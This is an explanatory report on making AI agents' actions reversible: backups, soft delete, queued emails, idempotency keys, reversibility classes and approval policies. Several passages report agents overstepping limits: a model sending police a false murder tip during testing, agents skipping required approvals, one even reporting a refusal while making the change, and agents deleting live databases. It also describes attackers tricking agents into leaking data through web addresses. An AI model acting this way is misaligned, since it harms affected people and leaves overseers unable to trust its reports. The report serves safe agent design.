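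Brown and Patterson delayed the final failure notice for incoming mail. When the server rejects a message, the sender learns immediately that delivery has failed but that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the administrator fixes the server within that time, the message arrives. Once the final notice has gone out, the software won't deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may already have responded to the failure in another way.

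The overhead was moderate except during replay. Three weeks of logs for 10,000 simulated users would have fit on a single 120 GB disk, and the tool added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail. Rewinding the system took almost ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround for the storage system. But the replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the original activity at peak load, so repeating a full day at that load would take more than 18 hours. Brown and Patterson attributed most of this slowness to logging in again for every action, which a better program could avoid. They measured speed and storage but had not yet tested whether administrators recovered better with the tool.

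Email is also a convenient case because the server only received and stored mail for its own users, and 13 kinds of request covered the most common functions. A wholesaler's system would need its own list of requests, with rules for orders, payments, price changes and deliveries. The replay would also have to avoid charging a customer's card twice.

### Undoing the wholesaler's deletion

Rewinding and replaying could restore the wholesaler's 4,000 deleted customers and keep the three days of orders that loading Monday's snapshot would lose. But this works only if the company had installed such a system before the deletion and every program that takes orders went through it.

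Putting back only the deleted rows is much simpler and leaves the new orders alone. A script can insert each saved customer whose customer number is still unused and list the rest for the staff. With soft delete, the script should clear the deletion mark only on rows that nobody has edited since Monday evening.

Even this can leave duplicate accounts to merge by hand. Suppose a deleted customer rang on Wednesday, and a clerk found no record and opened a second account to take the order. The script would restore the old account without any conflict, because the two accounts have different numbers. The customer's discount would then be on the old account and the latest order on the new one. Staff could find most of these pairs by searching for restored customers who share a telephone number with an account opened since Monday, and then merge them.

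## What can be done about effects that leave the system?

All the methods so far restore data that the operator controls, so they can't recall the 4,000 account closure emails in the customers' inboxes. If the wholesaler restored its mail server to Monday afternoon, it would only lose its record of having sent them.

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before agents existed, while studying how a group of programs can recover from a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) describes programs that save their states from time to time and send each other messages. If a stock program sends a billing program a message that an order has left the warehouse, then crashes and returns to a state saved before it sent the message, the billing program holds a message that the stock program has no record of sending. The recovery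 software can fix this by also returning the billing program to an earlier state, along with any program it has sent messages to since.

Rollback can't undo output that has already left the system. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed to a customer. Before sending any output, the system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails afterwards. Researchers call this the *output commit problem*. The usual solution is to delay each output until the system has saved its state or a log.

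That is enough for a crash, because the withdrawal from the cash machine was correct and the bank only has to keep a record of it. But an agent's output may be wrong, so its operator also needs some reason to think the output is right before releasing it.

### What a refund or a correction leaves behind

Some effects outside the system are much easier to repair than others. These are invented examples:

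| Mistake | What the operator can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booked for the wrong week | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Card charged twice | Refund one charge | Several days without the money |
| Account closure notice sent by mistake | Send a correction | Some customers have already found another supplier |
| Customer's prices sent to a competitor | Ask the competitor to delete them | The competitor knows the prices |
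| Warehouse freezer switched off overnight | Switch it on again | Spoiled food |

The operator can cancel the booking and refund the charge at a cost, and can often reduce that cost by choosing different terms in advance. A refundable fare costs more, but the difference may be worth paying when an automated agent does the booking. Many payment services let a shop reserve an amount on a card and collect it later, so a mistake found before collection requires no refund.

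A correction to the closure notice helps only customers who read it before acting on the original, so sending it quickly matters more than perfecting the wording. Nothing can undo the price leak or the food spoilage. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless but doesn't recover anything that someone copied in the meantime.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages, on a police site, had a form for tips.

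Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

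The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". That seems a fair description of what happened, but the outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic could have withdrawn it, but by then the detective might have spent days on it or told the victim's family about a new witness.

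Resetting the test environment would have done nothing about the tip. A ban on specific actions also failed, because the list left one out. Blocking anything that sends text to an outside site, unless someone has approved that site, would probably have worked better. This would also stop some harmless searches, but nobody outside the company needs to receive anything from a test. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

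### Keeping the email in a queue

An agent that serves real customers does have to send things. The main remedy is to hold back whatever nobody can recall until the rest of the job is settled. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that does this and explain it with an agent that books a holiday. The agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation to the traveller:

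1. Atomix makes the three reservations as soon as the agent asks for them, because the agent needs real confirmations and someone can still cancel. It also notes how to cancel each one.
2. When the agent sends the email, Atomix puts it in a queue and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. The program that manages the agent declares the job complete. From then on, Atomix rejects any further action as part of this job.
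4. Atomix waits for earlier jobs that involve the same bookings to finish, and checks that nothing the agent relied on has changed. The operator can add a check here too.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix *commits* the job, which means that it accepts the reservations as final and sends the email. If the flight has failed, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order, as in a saga, and discards the email.

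In the second case the traveller may have to pay the hotel's cancellation fee, but doesn't receive a confirmation for a trip that won't take place. The hotel sees the booking appear and then disappear, and nobody else can book the room in the meantime. Atomix allows this because it works with ordinary booking services, which can't hide a reservation until the job commits.

### How well the queue worked

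Mohammadi and colleagues set up jobs in which the email should never go out, because a tool had failed, the agent had chosen another plan, its information was out of date, a final check had refused the job, or time had run out. They ran each of these five situations 100 times with each method, against a real mail and web sink that recorded whatever arrived:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
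|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating after a failure | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay (restore the agent's saved state and continue) | 200 |
| Locks, a change log and rollback | 0 |
| Reserve first, confirm later | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

In 500 matching jobs where the email was valid, every method sent all 500, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking legitimate mail. Two older methods did equally well, but only because programmers had written extra code for the email tool, 50 lines for one and 30 for the other, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result therefore supports holding messages back in general, and Atomix's main advantage is that it takes less work.

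The last row matters most to an operator because Atomix holds an email only if someone has labelled the email tool as irreversible. With the wrong label, it sent 60% of the invalid emails. Such labels can be wrong, as developers' safety hints sometimes are. A tool without a label should count as irreversible, as in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme. Atomix also can't hold a call that bypasses it, so the agent shouldn't have another route to the mail server.

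Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether agents could finish their work when tools kept failing. They had GPT-4.1 handle simulated customer service for a shop and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. A success counted as clean only if it left no duplicate or half-cancelled effects. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, checkpoint replay finished 53%, and the other six methods finished between 0% and 7%.

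The difference between 57% and 53% is one task out of 30, which is too small to be meaningful. Atomix finished only 60% of a smaller set of tasks even when there were no faults, which suggests that the agent's own ability was the main limit. The gap between Atomix and the other methods is real but depends on the kind of task. On web browsing tasks with the same fault rate, the method with locks and rollback finished 48%, compared with 57% for Atomix. The 200 stray emails, rather than the number of tasks finished, distinguish Atomix from checkpoint replay.

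A queue can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. Suppose the holiday job ends with a transfer to a tour guide and an email saying that the guide has been paid. If Atomix sends the email and the transfer then fails repeatedly, the email is false. Atomix records which action went out, but it can't prevent one from happening without the other, because a mail server and a bank have no common way to commit. The operator can at least schedule the action that is more likely to fail, here the transfer, before the other.

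### A completed job can still be a mistake

Atomix wouldn't have helped the wholesaler much on its own. The agent's deletion ran without an error, so Atomix would have committed the job and released all 4,000 emails. Mohammadi and colleagues rely on the operator's own check to determine whether a job makes sense, and that check could miss the telephone customers just as a commit guard could.

The emails need to go out late enough for somebody to notice the mistake first. The wholesaler's soft delete already waits 30 days before removing the rows. If the closure notices had gone out on that day instead of overnight, clearing the marks on Thursday could also have removed the notices from the queue. Brown and Patterson's email server similarly delayed the final notice of a failed delivery.

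The right delay depends on how quickly people find mistakes and how quickly the message loses its value. Suppose there is a 30% chance each day that someone notices a mistake that nobody has noticed before. A delay of *h* days then catches it with probability

1 − 0.7ʰ

This is 30% after one day, 66% after three and 92% after seven. Another week adds only about seven percentage points. A closure notice can easily wait a week, but delaying an order confirmation by a day would worry the customer, and a fraud warning may be useless after an hour. Waiting also helps only if somebody is looking at the data or the queue, as the calculation assumes.

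For some messages it is better to change the content. The wholesaler could write to customers at the start of the 30 days to say that their accounts will close unless they object. This message is still an external effect, and sending it by mistake would annoy people, but customers would report the mistake while the company could still correct it easily.

A message can't be held back if the agent needs the reply to continue, as when it asks a supplier for a price. The operator can split such a job at that point, settling the earlier work before the agent sends the message and treating the work after the reply as a separate job.

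### Did the payment go through?

Once a request has left the system, the operator may not know whether it arrived. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent. The agent sees only a timeout, which would look the same if the request had never arrived. Trying again would charge the customer twice, but if the first request had been lost, not trying again would let the subscription lapse.

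Engineers call this a *lost acknowledgment*, and the usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies one intended action however often someone sends the request:

1. The agent's software creates a key for the renewal, such as "renewal-99-October", and sends it with the request.
2. The payment service charges the card and stores the key together with its reply.
3. The reply gets lost, and the software sends the request again with the same key.
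4. The service finds the key in its records, leaves the card alone and returns the stored reply.

If the first request never arrived, the service doesn't find the key and charges the card as normal. The agent can therefore retry safely without checking whether the first request arrived.

The key has to stay the same for a retry and change for a new purchase. Sah and colleagues calculate it from the task, the tool and the inputs, so the software gets the same key even after a restart. But if a customer wants two identical gift cards in one order, both requests get the same key and the service ignores the second. The shop can avoid this by giving each item its own number in the order records and using that number in the key, as long as the software saves the number before sending the request.

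### How often agents repeat an action

UndoBench measures how agents cope with lost acknowledgments. Sah and colleagues wrote 36 simulated business tasks, including payments, messages and database changes, and kept 12 for the final test. They ran each test case twice under the same settings, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgment. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed because it couldn't recover from the lost acknowledgment or because it couldn't do the task anyway.

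The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), in 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one run without a fault and one with a fault. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the runs without a fault. When they did, they also succeeded in the paired run with a fault only 46.7% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. The simplest method, which resends a failed request up to three times, produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials.

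Sah and colleagues then repeated the test with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2:

| Model | Success without a fault | Duplicates with simple retry | Recovery with simple retry | Recovery with keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (both models) | 83.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 65.6% | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 51.3% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

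The newer models recovered less often than the small ones. This probably reflects the method more than the models, because the retry program resends the request whichever model is used. Still, the result suggests that an operator can't expect a better model to solve the problem while the software around it retries blindly.

The keys seem to have helped only a little, and with 12 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. They helped so little because a key does nothing unless the service stores it, and only three of the 12 services did. On those three, the Llama agents recovered every time. Recovery on the subscription renewal, for example, rose from 40% with simple retry to 100% with keys. In five tasks whose services had no protection against duplicates, retrying produced a duplicate in all 400 trials, even with a key attached.

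When Sah and colleagues added support for idempotency keys to all 12 services, the two commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates. Most of the 21 remaining failures occurred because the model gave an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool. An operator would therefore benefit from checking whether a payment service supports idempotency keys, and how long it stores them, before giving an agent access to it.

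Without key support, the software can look before it retries, for instance by asking the payment service for a list of recent charges. Sah and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks with several steps each, using the commercial models and varying when the fault happened. These are the recovery rates:

| When the fault happened | Simple retry | Keys where supported | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
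| Before the service changed anything | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

Checking first helps most when the change is complete and only the reply is missing. When the service stops halfway, the agent may find nothing useful, or find a problem it has no permitted way to repair. All the successes in the middle row came from one task, in which a public list showed that a new cloud service was already running, so the agent could continue. In another task, the failure left a lock file that blocked every further attempt.

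### Why a restored agent may pay again

Restoring an agent's memory can cause the same double payment even when no reply is lost. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500, receives the confirmation and then crashes on an unrelated step. The software restores the agent to a state saved just before the payment. The bank has recorded the first payment, but the agent's restored memory has no record of it, so the agent pays again.

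An ordinary program would probably be safe here. The recovery methods that Elnozahy and colleagues describe often rely on a program repeating its actions exactly when given the same inputs, so it would send the same reference number and the bank would recognise the repeat. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. If the agent makes up its own reference number, the second payment gets a new one and looks like a separate transaction.

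They tested this with a simulated bank that rejects repeated reference numbers, using the Claude Code program with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without one. Because the test used a single model and a deliberately simple set-up, this result doesn't estimate how often the problem happens in practice. But they also found complaints about unwanted repeats or leftover effects for all 12 agent frameworks they looked at, including emails that were sent again and customers who paid twice.

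Restoring an agent can also bring back used approvals in the same way. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, restoring the agent to the moment before the deletion gives it an approval that looks unused. In the tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused every attempt to reuse one.

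The remedy that Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose is a record of external effects that the restoration doesn't touch. When a restored agent makes a call, the software compares it with the record:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, such as the same amount to the same supplier, the agent gets the recorded reply and no money moves.
- If the call differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, the software blocks it and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new line of work.
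- If the call relies on an approval that the agent has already used, the software warns the agent before the call goes out.

A second language model decides which differences matter, since a new time or reference number is usually harmless and a new amount usually isn't. It can get this wrong, because two payments of $500 to the same supplier might be a mistake or two separate invoices. Zheng, Yang and colleagues haven't built or tested the system, so there are no figures on how often it would confuse the two. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes an existing recovery tool, Crab, that also gives a restored agent saved replies so that it doesn't repeat what it has already done.

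For payments, the operator can avoid most of this guesswork by taking the key from the invoice number instead of letting the agent supply one, as with the version numbers in commit guards. If the bank or payment service supports keys, it can then detect a repeated payment request.

The software should write "about to pay invoice 3117" before it sends the payment, and add the result afterwards. If it records the payment only after the bank has confirmed it, a crash in between leaves a payment without an entry. When an entry has no result, someone has to ask the bank whether the payment went through, because the record alone can't show that. UndoBench included a method that kept such a record on the agent's side but could not query the service, and it recovered hardly more often than simple retry (43.9% compared with 42.8%).

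The same record is useful after a mistake that nobody can undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) argues that an agent's external commitments should stay traceable to whatever authorised them. For the wholesaler, that would mean a list of who received a closure notice, when, and which deletion triggered it. The staff could then write to those 4,000 customers within minutes of finding the mistake. The list has to be stored where the recovery won't overwrite it, because restoring Monday's snapshot of the whole system would also erase Monday night's entries.

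## How much freedom should an agent get because its actions can be undone?

An operator who can undo an agent's changes has less reason to approve each one in advance, and can spend limited review time on the actions that are hard to undo. Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 200 actions a day and a manager has 20 minutes to check them. Checking them all leaves six seconds for each. If only ten are hard to undo, the manager can spend two minutes on each of those and let the agent take the rest without approval.

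Jarmak (2026) makes the same argument for software teams in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. When every action gets the same review, the work grows with the number of actions until reviewers skim or the queue stalls. Jarmak cites an experiment in which sending only selected cases to people improved the detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15%, compared with reviewing everything. The monitors selected suspicious actions, not irreversible ones, so the experiment supports selective review more than it supports selecting by reversibility.

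*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Users seem to think similarly. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students who used a general-purpose agent gave it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. They also regretted actions the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. In those cases an undo wouldn't have helped, because there was no error to reverse.

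### A policy for each class

Waghmare and Sufi suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each of their five classes. The examples here are invented:

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act freely | Count inactive customers |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Correct a postcode after saving the old one |
| R2, compensable | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Rebook a delivery for a fee |
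| R3, hard to recover | Ask each time | Change an employee's access rights |
| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | Email customers |

A person can still authorise an R4 action, so in practice R3 and R4 differ little. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and relies on the agent's existing permissions for R0 and R1. A budget for R2 should limit the total cost as well as the cost of each action, because the wholesaler might be willing to pay one $20 rebooking fee but not 500 of them.

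*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that an agent may act alone only if someone could reverse the action in less than five minutes. This would rule out relying on a backup that takes three hours to load. But a five-minute undo doesn't help much if nobody notices the mistake for days.

Neither policy accounts for the size of a mistake, so an operator also needs a limit on size. Soft-deleting 4,000 customers without sending emails could count as R1, so the agent would do it first and report it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility doesn't replace limits based on severity or permission, and Jarmak treats it as one of several factors, including the expected consequence.

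### Late discoveries and wrong labels

Recoverable harm is still harm. PocketOS got its data back, but only after its founder had spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings.

"Act, then notify" also depends on somebody reading the notice before the saved copy expires, because an R1 action then becomes R4. If the agent sends 50 notices a day, people will probably stop reading them, as happens with approval requests. A daily summary with the largest changes at the top is more likely to be read.

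An action can also be labelled "reversible" because its data can be restored, even when restoring the data doesn't undo everything the action did. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave agents a change that needed approval from a company's advisory board, so the right response was to stop and wait. At least one model in each of the six families tested went ahead without approval in some runs, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. The tool was labelled "reversible" because it only edits a database field. Someone can reset the field, but that doesn't supply the approval the agent skipped. Resetting it may be good enough if nobody has acted on the change yet, but the label was misleading if engineers have already started work because of it.

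One successful trial is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. In Khurdi's tests, no task caused damage in every run. At Opus's rate of damage, ten runs in a row would all be clean about 18% of the time, and an operator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. In one model family, the agent made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused, so the operator should compare the database before and after each trial instead of relying on the agent's report.

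### Do people take more risks when they have an undo?

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, worry that easy recovery will make developers careless. Confirmation requests annoy users, so a developer who knows the software can reverse most mistakes may let the agent guess more often. The developer gets a smoother product, while other people have to deal with the extra mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Safety engineers have long debated a similar idea, that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts.

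Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that has not been measured. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether operators check less once they have an undo, and the nearest evidence is ambiguous:

- *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) tested whether people rely less on an assistant for riskier database operations. They didn't, and used it somewhat more for deleting records than for updating them. But the comparison was between operations, not between having an undo and lacking one.
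- Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving to monitoring, and the data doesn't show whether having an undo played any part.

A direct test would give similar operators the same agent, with and without a working undo, and count the bad actions they let through.

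The cost formula can be used to estimate how much more careless a backup would have to make people before it stopped being worth having. In the earlier example, a $50 backup that works 95% of the time cut the expected cost of a change from $10,000 to $645. The error rate could rise from 1% to nearly 17% before the operator was worse off than without the backup. Such a large increase seems unlikely, so for restorable data an undo is probably worth having even if it makes people less careful. But the calculation leaves out everything the backup can't undo, such as emails sent by mistake. If the operator drops a review because of the backup and mistakes double, the number of mistaken emails doubles too.

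Bhatia and Neuman propose treating each rollback as a near miss, as airlines do with incidents in which nobody was hurt. Even after a clean undo, the mistake would count permanently against the agent and reduce how much others trust it. This seems sensible as long as it doesn't penalize the people who press the undo button, since they might otherwise hesitate to use it.

### Would the labels mean fewer interruptions?

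Waghmare and Sufi tested their policy on 2,158 recorded runs from two public test suites. One contains planted malicious instructions and the other simulates customer service. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given rule would have required approval, without running the agent again.

The simplest rule requires approval before any call that changes something. The *session-aware* rule uses the reversibility classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats every call that could send data outside as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

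| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Session-aware | 1,904 | 29 |
| Session-aware, with web reading treated as harmless | 1,891 | 18 |

The session-aware rule produced nine more requests than the read/write rule, so this test does not support the idea that reversibility labels reduce interruptions. Even with web reading treated as harmless, the labels eliminated only four requests out of 1,895, probably because few of the recorded changes were restorable. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy before each eligible edit to a private file, which would move the edit to R1. Only 15 edits qualified, and one of those was in a harmless run. The labels can reduce interruptions only after the operator has made more of the agent's changes restorable.

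The session-aware rule caught 11 additional attacks, all because it guards against data leaking through web addresses. Opening a page normally counts as reading, but an attacker can steal a customer's details by tricking the agent into opening an address that contains those details and points to the attacker's server. Guarding against this is reasonable, but a read/write rule with the same precaution might have caught the same 11 attacks, in which case the reversibility classes added nothing.

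The 29 are also only part of the 47 attacks that succeeded. Waghmare and Sufi couldn't link any of the other 18 to a single action. "Caught" means that the rule would have required a person's approval, which the person might still have given.

If the savings depend on having more ways to undo things, research so far offers little help. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and only 27 (6%) included any form of rollback. It was the rarest of the ten capabilities they looked for, while 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only reverse changes to the agent's own memory, so even fewer undo an outside effect such as a payment. The 6% is a share of published research, not of working agents, and an operator can use an ordinary database backup with any agent.

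### How often agents do something irreversible

Measurements from 2026 of how often agents' actions can't be undone range from under 1% to about a third because they count different things. Anthropic's estimate is the lowest, at 0.8% of all actions its customers' agents took, whether or not they were mistakes. The company also estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with some safeguard and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Its model tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%.

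OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures mistakes in office tasks that the company deliberately made difficult, with vague instructions and similar-looking files. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and tests both with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first:

| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
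| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Backups help most with destructive actions, which were the rarest of these mistakes and disappeared with the newer model. Transactions, leaks and messages remained, and a backup can't reverse any of them. If this pattern holds outside the tests, holding actions back will matter more relative to restoring data as agents improve.

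Stopping backups would be premature, though. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests, each with a matching control that lacked the hazard the report blamed. One test recreates a coding agent's deletion of a company's live database. The software's test suite uses the live database in that version and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live data in about half the sessions with the live database and never in the control. Across all the incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker; the agent did what the task asked and missed an ordinary danger.

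### What developers and official bodies advise

OpenAI and Anthropic both want people to remain able to step in. OpenAI's policy for its deployed agents lists actions that need the user's approval, such as certain messages and purchases. Anthropic puts more emphasis on people being able to see what an agent is doing and stop it. It advises regulators against requiring approval for every action, because that creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits from fewer interruptions, but its advice fits the evidence on constant approval requests. The two positions are compatible if the list of actions that need approval is short.

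In February 2026, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project to demonstrate how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and log their actions, according to Bhatia and Neuman. This would help an operator establish who authorised a deletion, but the operator would still need a way to reverse it.

Jarmak gives the most useful advice on how much freedom an agent should get. An operator should widen an agent's authority for one kind of action at a time, and shouldn't treat success with one kind as evidence about another. For example, a year of correct postcode edits would not entitle the wholesaler's agent to send emails. Some actions should always need approval, however good the agent's record is.

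### Which failures each safeguard covers

Undo, access limits and approval fail in different situations, which is the main reason to combine them:

| Mistake | Undo | Access limits | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the wrong rows in a table it has to edit | Yes, if noticed in time | No | Only if the reviewer spots it |
| Agent finds a key and deletes a production volume | Yes, if the backup is out of reach | Yes, if the key can't delete volumes | No, if the request bypasses the approval step |
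| Agent sends private prices to a competitor | No | Yes, if it can't contact outsiders | Only if the reviewer spots it |
| Agent skips a required sign-off | Restores the data only | Yes, if the system enforces the sign-off | Yes, if the agent can't go around it |
| Agent makes small errors that surface a year later | Only with very long retention | No | Unlikely |

Where the agent doesn't need access, limiting it is the strongest protection, because the limit works even if nobody notices a problem. Wang and colleagues therefore advise keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach. Undo matters most for the first row, where the agent needs the permission it misuses.

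In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking the user to confirm eliminated the harm for all five models. Real users may do worse, as Anthropic's testers did. The information in the request probably matters. Wang and colleagues found that a warning to the agent reduced harm if it named the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. This was a test on agents, but a person who sees "Run tests?" isn't told about the danger either.

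A request for approval can also come too late. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency then demands far more personal data than it needs. A security monitor stops the job, which protects the data but forfeits the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the user should have been able to choose which loss to accept. An operator should therefore require approval at the last point where stopping loses nothing, which in this case is before the agent pays the deposit.

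### Deleting inactive accounts

OpenAI warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. The routine-sounding instruction "delete inactive accounts" covers three separate actions: marking the accounts, telling the customers, and erasing the data. The wholesaler can give the agent a different amount of freedom for each.

Before the agent starts, a script backs up the customer table and every table that refers to it, and confirms that the copy is in separate storage. The company keeps this copy for 90 days. A staff member restores a few test accounts and checks that their discounts, notes and orders come back too.

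The agent then marks accounts instead of deleting them. For the first week, customers can still log in, clerks can still find the accounts, and any login or order clears the mark. The action stays in R1 because no outsider sees the change. A telephone customer who orders on Wednesday corrects the agent's mistake without knowing about it.

All email is held back during that week. On day 7, 50 of the remaining customers get a message saying that their accounts will close in 30 days unless they object. The rest get it two days later. The data is erased on day 40, so every customer has at least 30 days to reply, and the staff have another 50 days before the backup expires.

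A manager approves the definition of "inactive" and the resulting list once, before the agent marks any accounts. Checking 1,000 names at ten seconds each would take almost three hours, and the manager would soon start skimming. It is better for the agent to give the manager the number of accounts, their total sales over the past three years, and the 20 accounts with the highest sales. Under the agent's original definition, the sales total would have been noticeably large because the list included 4,000 telephone customers who had bought recently.

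| Step | Class | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| List inactive accounts | R0 | The agent |
| Mark the first list | R1 | A manager, because of its size |
| Mark up to 50 accounts in later months | R1 | The agent, which then notifies the manager |
| Send the closure warning | R4 | A manager, for each batch |
| Erase the data | R4 | A manager, using an account the agent can't access |

The database should enforce the limit of 50, so the agent can't exceed it by misreading an instruction. The agent's notice should list the accounts it marked and the date each step becomes irreversible.

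Any customer service employee can restore a single account by clearing its deletion mark, since making the customer wait for a manager would add to the harm. The database administrator should handle restoring many accounts at once, because they can check for later edits and duplicate accounts. The agent shouldn't restore anything on its own initiative. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the job, and it had to train a later version not to revert them. An agent trying to repair the customer table could overwrite a salesperson's work in the same way.

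If staff have to restore an account because the agent chose wrongly, the manager goes back to approving every list until someone finds the cause. After six months without such a case, the limit could rise from 50 accounts to 100. The emails and the erasure would still need a manager's approval.
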